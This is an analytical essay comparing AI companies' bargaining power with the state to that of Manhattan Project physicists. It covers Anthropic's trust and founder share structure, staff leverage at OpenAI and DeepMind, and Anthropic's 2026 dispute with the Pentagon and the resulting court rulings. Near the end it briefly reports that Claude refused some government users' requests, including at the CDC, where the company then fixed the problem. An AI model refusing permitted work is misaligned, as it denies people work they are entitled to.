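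Anthropic, which became a public company in November 2026, divides control between a trust and its founders. The trust's members elect a majority of the company's directors and are supposed to have no financial interest in it, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. That share lapses once their joint holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's powers have no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. One of the trustees, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. That work resembles the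 old physicists' advisory role, but as a trustee he also helps elect most of Anthropic's board.

However, the trust does not manage the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces control from the trust and the founders to the directors, who supervise the executives. The executives and their staff decide how to train, price and moderate the model. So the people who choose most of the board don't approve individual refusals and have no authority over strategy. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board, even on the release of a dangerous model.

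Google DeepMind belongs to Google and has no controlling foundation or trust, so Google's management can agree to a contract that DeepMind's researchers oppose.

Outside investors have few formal powers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Google both hold Anthropic shares without votes. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, investors with preferred shares elected one of Anthropic's seven directors until the public offering, but the founders' share can now decide all the seats that the trust does not fill. Investors still matter when a company needs money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. An executive with bills that large has to consider how investors would react to a fight with a government, whether or not they can vote.

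### Do the researchers share the company's leverage?

AI researchers are in much the same position as the physicists, because someone else owns what they make. The leverage that comes from keeping the weights belongs to the company, and the executives who control the weights are in a position closer to Groves's than to Oppenheimer's. People who argue from precedent tend to miss this and compare the physicists with AI developers as if both were groups of scientists.

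Anthropic's employees have some formal power that the staff at Los Alamos lacked. Employees other than the founders get a class of shares that can vote on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, but the employees can't do this without the founders' support.

Staff have achieved more by threatening to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. They had a strong alternative to staying, because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

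But they used this leverage to restore their chief executive, which the investors also wanted. The revolt is good evidence that united staff can defeat a board, but much weaker evidence that they could make executives and investors give up a government contract. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so the revolt was not a victory for one side in an argument about safety.

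Google's history is a better test of that. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2026 staff objections had much less effect. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, then a researcher there, recounts trying to stop Google from agreeing to a new Pentagon deal. He appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Google signed the deal anyway, and nobody evaluated the framework Turner had proposed.

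Google announced its classified contract in April. In June, a Google director resigned over the company's military AI work, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, left for similar reasons in October. Biddle interviewed her about the decision in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The BBC spoke to several other workers who had resigned or were preparing to (quoted in *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, Slashdot, 2026).

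These departures do not seem to have made Google lose the contract or withdraw from it. Even if they had, the Pentagon had other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Liguori may also have won a change to researchers' contracts. When she left DeepMind, she published its employment contract for researchers, which barred them from ever disparaging the company. The company is now considering amending that clause, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). As with Bacher in 1943, the employer gave ground on the conditions of employment while the military work continued.

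DeepMind's London staff are now trying to bargain over what they work on. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 people would qualify for membership if the effort succeeds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. Steinhorn says the union would represent 1,200. The organisers want a right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that would let a military automate killing without restriction.

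Management replies that employees can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. This has some basis, because Britain's statutory procedure covers pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other subjects. So a vote for the union would not by itself give staff a veto over military contracts, or even the right to refuse to work on them.

The staff do have some bargaining strength. Steinhorn describes researchers who are hard to replace and a personnel department so worried about losing people that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. Elsewhere at Google, employees have more reason to worry about their jobs, and those who expect to be laid off can't gain much by threatening to quit. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that union leaders delivered the petition, with 4,500 signatures, in July.

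Liguori argues that AI companies could not withstand a strike, because their models need continuous maintenance. AI staff can interrupt a service that customers are still using, whereas by late August 1945 a strike at Los Alamos could not have affected the bombs already dropped. However, a model that is already running would probably keep answering requests for some time without its researchers. A strike would first disrupt development of the next model, which would hurt the company before it hurt a government with other suppliers.

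An individual right to refuse would put less pressure on either of them, because the company could give the work to a willing colleague, much as the government found physicists who would build the hydrogen bomb.

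## What changes when the state is not the only customer?

Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. It weakens the seller, who cannot take a bad offer to another buyer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government pays a laboratory 10 units a year, and that the laboratory could earn 3 from other work. If the government attaches unwelcome conditions, the laboratory does better to accept them unless they cost it more than 7. If a private customer would pay 9, the laboratory does better to refuse any condition that costs it more than 1.

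A government that is the only buyer does not always get its way. If only one laboratory can do the work, the government has no good alternative either. Finding more customers reduces what a developer loses by refusing the government, without raising what the government loses.

### One buyer for physics

Before the war, physicists could turn to private donors for equipment. Alfred Loomis, for example, used his own fortune to support several of Ernest Lawrence's projects at Berkeley. Physics soon needed more money than such donors could provide. The historian Paul Forman found that American funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the war. According to Forman's figures, reported in Kaiser (2020), defence-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though Congress had set up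 a civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

Forman counted the AEC as defence-related, which is fair because the agency, though civilian, ran the nuclear weapons complex. His figures cover research funds, so a professor who turned the money down could probably have kept a teaching post but would have struggled to get a large machine. Physics was close to a monopsony, but the money came from more than one agency, and Lawrence had the connections to go around the AEC. He sometimes took his pet projects straight to the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to AIP's *Ernest Lawrence in the Cold War*.

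Financial dependence did not keep physicists quiet. The GAC advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, the same year as the 96 percent figure. In *Cold War Classroom*, Kaiser (2020) criticises Forman's analysis as "dollar determinism" because it does not explain how patronage might shape physicists' ideas.

The AEC could be a generous buyer, too. In 1948 the GAC thought science needed only one accelerator of a new and very powerful type, but the AEC overruled it and built two to avoid hurting physicists' "morale". An AEC memo of July 1951 proposed one accelerator for every five nuclear physicists eager to use one. The AEC wanted physicists to be available and was willing to provide machines to keep them so, but it gave them no control over weapons in return. These good terms ended with the boom. In 1963 the job registry of the American Institute of Physics had 514 openings for 449 students,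 but by 1971 it had 53 openings for 1,053.

### How the University of California stayed at Los Alamos

One supplier, the University of California, did try to leave. It had run Los Alamos under contract since 1943, and *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* describes its attempts to give up the contract. As early as March 1944, Underhill told Oppenheimer to plan for "tapering off". After the war the Army seemed to want the same thing, and Nichols ordered the university to end the contract on 2 March 1946. But Congress was still debating the law that would create the AEC, and the end date was repeatedly postponed.

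After the law passed in August 1946, the Regents announced that they wanted to hand over the laboratory around October. Sproul said he would be very happy to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico", but he wanted to keep Lawrence as close to atomic energy as he could. Underhill later gave notice that the university would leave on 30 June 1947. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, replied that the university was "uniquely qualified" to run a laboratory that had to operate without interruption. Underhill agreed to one more year and wrote to the laboratory's director that it would definitely be the last.

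That autumn, Lawrence gave the university a reason to stay. He wanted $9.6 million from the AEC for a new accelerator, the Bevatron. In August he had hosted the AEC and the GAC at Bohemian Grove, a private retreat in California, and persuaded them to provide $15 million for accelerators across the country. He expected to get most of that money, but Rabi persuaded the GAC to wait for a competing proposal from Brookhaven, a new AEC laboratory in New York State. Underhill warned Sproul that some people felt it was "time to break" the university's atomic "trust".

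Underhill also reported that officials were arranging for the president to summon him to the White House to press the university to stay. He doubted that the university could resist. He told Sproul that the Regents might now cooperate, especially if this helped finance the Bevatron. In January 1948 Wilson told Sproul that the university need only act as the AEC's agent at Los Alamos, and that Lawrence would have a "free run of the place". The university stayed, and Lawrence got the Bevatron.

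Seidel's history records no explicit threat to the Bevatron. Nobody needed to make one, because the university depended on a single buyer and wanted to stop supplying it with one thing while asking it to fund another.

The university did have leverage, because the AEC had no replacement ready. The AEC made concessions on authority and responsibility and funded the machine. But the university got these concessions in return for staying, and they mostly benefited Lawrence, while the Regents kept a burden they had wanted to drop. Even Lawrence did not get everything he wanted funded. In 1952, after the first stage of another of his accelerators had cost $21 million, the AEC cancelled the second stage in favour of cheaper ways to produce neutrons.

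### How much AI companies earn from defence

AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). By the end of October it was selling at a rate of about $81 billion a year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50 percent from the second quarter to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

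The best-known defence contracts are tiny by comparison. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If Anthropic had received the full $200 million in the first nine months of 2026, that would have been 0.6 percent of its $33.2 billion revenue for the period. For OpenAI, $200 million is 0.5 percent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

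These figures are rough. The government's real share would be smaller because the $200 million was a ceiling and the Pentagon has since cut Anthropic off. But the calculation also leaves out civilian agencies, later agreements and sales through other contractors, which would make the share larger. Even if the government had bought ten times as much, it would have supplied about 6 percent of Anthropic's revenue, whereas defence-related agencies supplied 96 to 98 percent of the money for academic physics.

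Other customers therefore give an AI developer a much better outside option than the physicists had. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful military use of its models (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $14 billion, and it rose to $47 billion by the start of June (Particle News, *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*) and to the $81 billion cited above by the end of October. We can't know how fast the company would have grown without the dispute, but it did not need federal sales to grow.

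A refusal can still cost a company much more than the contract. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts. A 5 percent drop in sales from the October rate would cost it about $4 billion a year, twenty times the ceiling on its Pentagon contract.

Anthropic's reliance on business customers may make this kind of loss more likely. Businesses provide about 80 percent of its revenue, and they include 8 of the 10 largest American companies, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which relies on reported internal figures. Large companies often have government contracts to protect, so they have more reason than household subscribers to avoid a supplier that officials dislike.

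Private customers also make it easier for the state to replace a developer, because they pay for the developer's rivals. The government had to fund a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, with its own money. With AI, businesses and households pay for the development of several competing models, and the Pentagon can choose among them. A developer with many customers can more easily refuse work it thinks is wrong, but refusing gives it no leverage over what the government does with another developer's model.

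### Investors, suppliers and rivals

A company that doesn't need government money may still badly need money from others. By late 2026 Anthropic had committed itself to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and some agreements require Anthropic to pay for capacity it does not use. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. That is more than its current annual rate of revenue, so it has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered.

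These commitments matter more when a company considers pausing development than when it refuses a customer. If Anthropic turns down one buyer, it loses that buyer's payments and any other business lost as a result. If it stopped developing new models, it could keep selling the current ones, but it would still have to pay for the compute while rivals released better models. If revenue fell 13 percent from the October rate, the coming year's commitments would take almost all of it, leaving almost nothing to pay staff.

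Anthropic appears to accept that it can't slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a promise to let evaluators work inside the company, with any further slowing dependent on the rest of the industry. He says Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, particularly since Google plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

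The bomb scientists also feared a rival, but that fear could end with Germany's surrender. No investor would have lost money if they had stopped work then.

Suppliers limit Anthropic's freedom as well. Its two largest compute deals are with Google and Amazon, and it also rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, compiles these deals from the suppliers' side. Google sells competing models, and SpaceX owns xAI, which does too. If either fell out with Anthropic, it could use the chips itself. All three suppliers also do business with the US government, so officials can put pressure on Anthropic through them.

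But suppliers may also protect the company. Amazon raised the stated value of its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the government ruined Anthropic, it would also hurt Amazon and its shareholders, who have influence in Washington. The University of California had no comparable allies in 1947, and its most influential professor wanted it to stay.

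### The fall in AI shares

The fall in AI shares between October and early December 2026 gives some idea of how exposed this financing is. When share prices drop, a developer has to give up more of the company to raise the same sum.

Anthropic sold shares to the public during its dispute with the Pentagon. On 18 November it set the price at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this was above the planned range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Two days later Anthropic announced that the banks running the sale had bought all the extra shares available to them (Anthropic, 2026). The company's own part of the sale raised about $92 billion before fees. Investors had read about the dispute in the prospectus, and they still valued Anthropic over 50% higher than they had in May.

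Mowshowitz counts another $131 billion that Anthropic already had on hand. Together, these sums would cover about three years of commitments at the coming year's level, even with no revenue, though the commitments grow in later years. Anthropic can therefore afford a quarrel with a customer, and probably a short pause. Its choice not to slow down unilaterally owes more to fear of rivals than to any immediate shortage of cash.

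OpenAI is in a weaker position. It has put off any public listing until 2027 and has been raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far off from profitability". Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). A company that is losing money and has to raise more in a falling market can't easily ignore investors who want it to make peace with the government.

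A falling market could reduce a developer's freedom within weeks, even if its models are just as capable as before. How much freedom it loses depends on how much cash it raised beforehand.

### When the state is a large buyer, or holds the permits

The government may become a much bigger customer. If it accounted for 10 percent of Anthropic's sales at the October rate, it would spend $8.1 billion a year. The company's annual revenue at that rate exceeds its commitments for the coming year by only about $10 billion, so losing the government's business would eliminate most of that margin. A buyer that accounts for a tenth of a company's sales can have much of the power of a sole buyer if the company's fixed costs are high.

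The state can also have power over a developer without buying anything from it. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, June 2026) identified the problem as the government's ability to shut the company down. Anthropic told investors that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Export licences are especially important because a developer can't fall back on foreign customers if its own government won't let it sell abroad.

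Companies' need for electricity gives officials another means of pressure. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, and with Google and the chip company Broadcom, provide for up to ten gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Building on that scale requires permits and power connections. State and local authorities control some of these, but federal officials can speed up or delay many projects.

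With these powers, a government could make the kind of bargain that kept the University of California at Los Alamos. It could approve a data centre that a company wants in return for the company accepting a military contract it would otherwise have refused. Defence revenue might still be less than 1 percent of the company's total, so the pressure would not show in its accounts.

The state's leverage has limits. A company can challenge a refused permit in court more easily than the University of California could have challenged a refused grant, and officials may find it hard to withdraw a permit once a data centre is running. A developer that stopped expanding would gradually need fewer favours from the state, but Anthropic has already ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing on the assumption that it will keep growing.

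## What happens when a builder refuses the state?

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British scientists because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and he asked to leave. Security officers confronted him with a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He could refute most of it, but he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. People often describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

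There is no sign that Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb, which the laboratory tested about seven months later. He was one physicist among hundreds, so the government lost very little when he left. He asked for no change of policy in return for staying, and his promise of silence kept his example from spreading to colleagues, who could have hurt the project by leaving together. He had more influence after the war as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

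### How the government got a second weapons laboratory

A whole laboratory is much harder to replace than one physicist, but by the mid-1950s the government had a working alternative to Los Alamos. Los Alamos had never refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, but its critics complained that it was too slow. In the traditional story, Edward Teller and the Air Force demanded a rival laboratory and overcame Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC between spring 1951 and spring 1952. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) calls that account not so much wrong as "partisan, highly colored, and incomplete". Hacker was Livermore's own historian, but his version is hardly self-serving, since it makes the laboratory's founding partly an accident.

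The Livermore site came from an unrelated project that failed. After the Soviet test of 1949, Ernest Lawrence proposed a giant accelerator to make tritium and other bomb materials, and the AEC approved a prototype in February 1950. The University of California would not support what was really a production plant, so Standard Oil's research arm formed a subsidiary to build it. The AEC had a contract with the new company by the end of March, so the university's refusal delayed the government by less than two months. The accelerator never ran reliably and the AEC cancelled it in 1952, but the agency still had the spacious site.

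Much of the case for the laboratory also rested on young Berkeley physicists who had gone to the site to prepare a measurement for a Los Alamos bomb test in May 1951. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, had both opposed a second laboratory, but later testified that they changed their minds partly because this experienced group could staff an existing facility. Pressure from the Air Force still mattered. According to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), the AEC's resistance began to weaken when the Air Force backed the idea in late 1951. Hacker's correction explains why giving in required so little of the AEC.

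Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a projected budget of $600,000. Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, exploded with so little force that some observers called them "fizzles". It had its first satisfactory results in 1955, and in 1957 the Navy chose it to develop the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. By the end of the 1960s most of the warheads in the American strategic stockpile were Livermore designs.

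The government needed about three years to turn Livermore into a credible supplier, and Lawrence thought the accelerator project had already saved at least a year. Livermore came too late to speed up the first hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos designed. Los Alamos therefore had something close to a monopoly on American bomb design for about twelve years, from 1943 to 1955. It could have resisted the government much more easily in 1950 than in 1960, but it never used its monopoly to refuse the government anything important.

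### Anthropic's two limits

The clearest case of an AI developer refusing the state is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibition was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it on the military's systems and could not see what officials asked the model to do.

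In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

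The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having a say in its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of its limits. Anthropic apparently meant this as a concession, but Michael saw it as "an approval role".

He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

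### The Pentagon's threats and penalties

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from certain government work on security grounds. He would also cut it off from other agencies and from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms' production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

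These threats rest on opposite assumptions about how much the Pentagon needed Claude. The government would have no reason to compel a company to supply something it can do without, and it would be reckless to exclude a company whose work is essential. The threats are still compatible as bargaining tactics, because either would make refusing worse for the company.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

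OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The deal apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". OpenAI may therefore have kept some protections in a different form, though Amodei was not a neutral judge of them. Google signed a classified contract in April, and the Pentagon also adopted xAI's Grok models. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so each of these companies presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records The Intercept sued to obtain, which show close relationships between the military and all four companies, including Anthropic. Officials looking for a replacement therefore already had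 relationships to build on.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon evidently still wanted Claude after declaring Anthropic a danger to national security. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Two rulings on two laws

Hegseth used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, along with Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the court weighed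 a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on almost every claim. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She had strong evidence. In the two years Anthropic's limits had been in place, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply chain risk. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

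On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
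| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result for this designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 concerns enemies and saboteurs, and Lin saw no reason to think that a company openly insisting on its contract terms was either. The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who shapes a product so that it won't do something. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but thought motive made no difference. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny. Congress also gave that court sole authority to review designations under the 2018 law, so Lin's decision could not bind it.

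The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government would not have imposed its penalties without the public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over the contract term, not its support for AI regulation. The rulings formally concerned different actions, but the same officials took those actions within days of each other in the same dispute. Lin's explanation better fits the timing and the officials' public language, but the D.C. Circuit's explains why the Pentagon would have wanted another supplier even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

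The courts also differed on what Anthropic could do to the military's systems. Michael had warned that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. The government stopped pressing the point and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. Lin considered this a risk with any software supplier. The D.C. Circuit thought the risk was enough to uphold the label, because Anthropic trains its preferences into each new version and the military can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the court noted several occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. Lin had discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model,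 and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The military had its own copy of Claude but still depended on Anthropic, which decided what the next version would be like.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as meaning something deceptive, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress had not meant to punish "honest and upfront enforcement" of a supplier's restrictions. Kevin Frazier similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described other kinds of threat.

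Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

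### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, had moved months earlier. On that schedule, replacing Anthropic would take about seven months from Hegseth's announcement, slightly longer than the Pentagon had planned, since its early March order allowed 180 days.

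Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake, regardless of the supplier. So in February, Anthropic was in roughly the same position as Los Alamos before Livermore opened. But the government needed three years to get good designs from Livermore, while OpenAI and xAI already had models it could adapt.

It is harder to say how much worse off the military was during and after the change, because nobody has published a measurement of its effect on military work. Michael, who had led the break with Anthropic and so had a strong motive to praise the alternatives, said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence that Claude itself was better, because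 the official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of software agents and email access.

The Pentagon's loss was also small because Anthropic refused only a contract term and never withdrew Claude, so the military could keep using it for each task until that task moved to another model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude was worth 10 units a month to the Pentagon and a rival's model 9, and that officials moved the work at a steady pace over seven months. The average task then ran on Claude for three and a half months and on the rival's model for the other three and a half, so the total loss was (10 − 9) × 3.5 = 3.5 units. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude on the first day, the average task would have had no model for the first three and a half months, and the loss would have been (10 × 3.5) + 3.5 = 38.5 units, eleven times as much.

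Anthropic had no technical way to cause that larger loss, because the military had its own installed copies. It could perhaps have gone to court to make the military stop using them, but it had offered to help with the transition, and Trump had threatened prosecution if it didn't help. A company that wants officials to trust its products will usually avoid withdrawing them suddenly, especially in wartime, but ruling that out means giving up most of its leverage over an existing customer.

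### What refusal cost Anthropic

By refusing, Anthropic risked losing a Pentagon contract worth at most $200 million. It told Lin that if the penalties took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". By that estimate, the penalties could have cost Anthropic at least ten times as much as losing the contract.

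Some of the damage appeared quickly. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that contractors had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some would have to re-engineer products that used Claude. The government was therefore also imposing costs on its other suppliers.

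But no measured loss of revenue has appeared, and sales kept growing fast. The government cited the company's rising valuation as evidence that it had not suffered irreparable harm. Lin replied that the increase only reflected her injunction, which had blocked the measures after a month.

She was right about the measures she had blocked, but the designation under the 2018 law remained in force throughout. Anthropic's growth therefore suggests that a developer can survive exclusion from the Pentagon's systems. It provides very little evidence about whether a developer could survive a ban on doing business with every military contractor, because the courts kept that ban from taking effect. The ban would have applied to Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers of compute.

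Anthropic may still lose customers outside the military because of the remaining designation. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers had conceded in the California case that a designation under section 3252 would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work. But after the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may find it simpler to stop using Claude than to prove that none of it reaches a military system.

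### A new model

Officials became friendlier to Anthropic when it had something new to offer. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials in several agencies, it announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. Trump had declared seven weeks earlier that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. According to news reports from about the time of the talks, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were beginning to use Mythos.

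Lin's injunction was already in force by then, so agencies were free to deal with the company. Even so, their interest suggests that a developer with the best model for an urgent problem can regain access to a government that has publicly cut it off. But on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, and the Pentagon went on replacing Claude. Anthropic gave the government access to Mythos and committed resources at no cost to national security customers, so it did not test its leverage by withholding the model.

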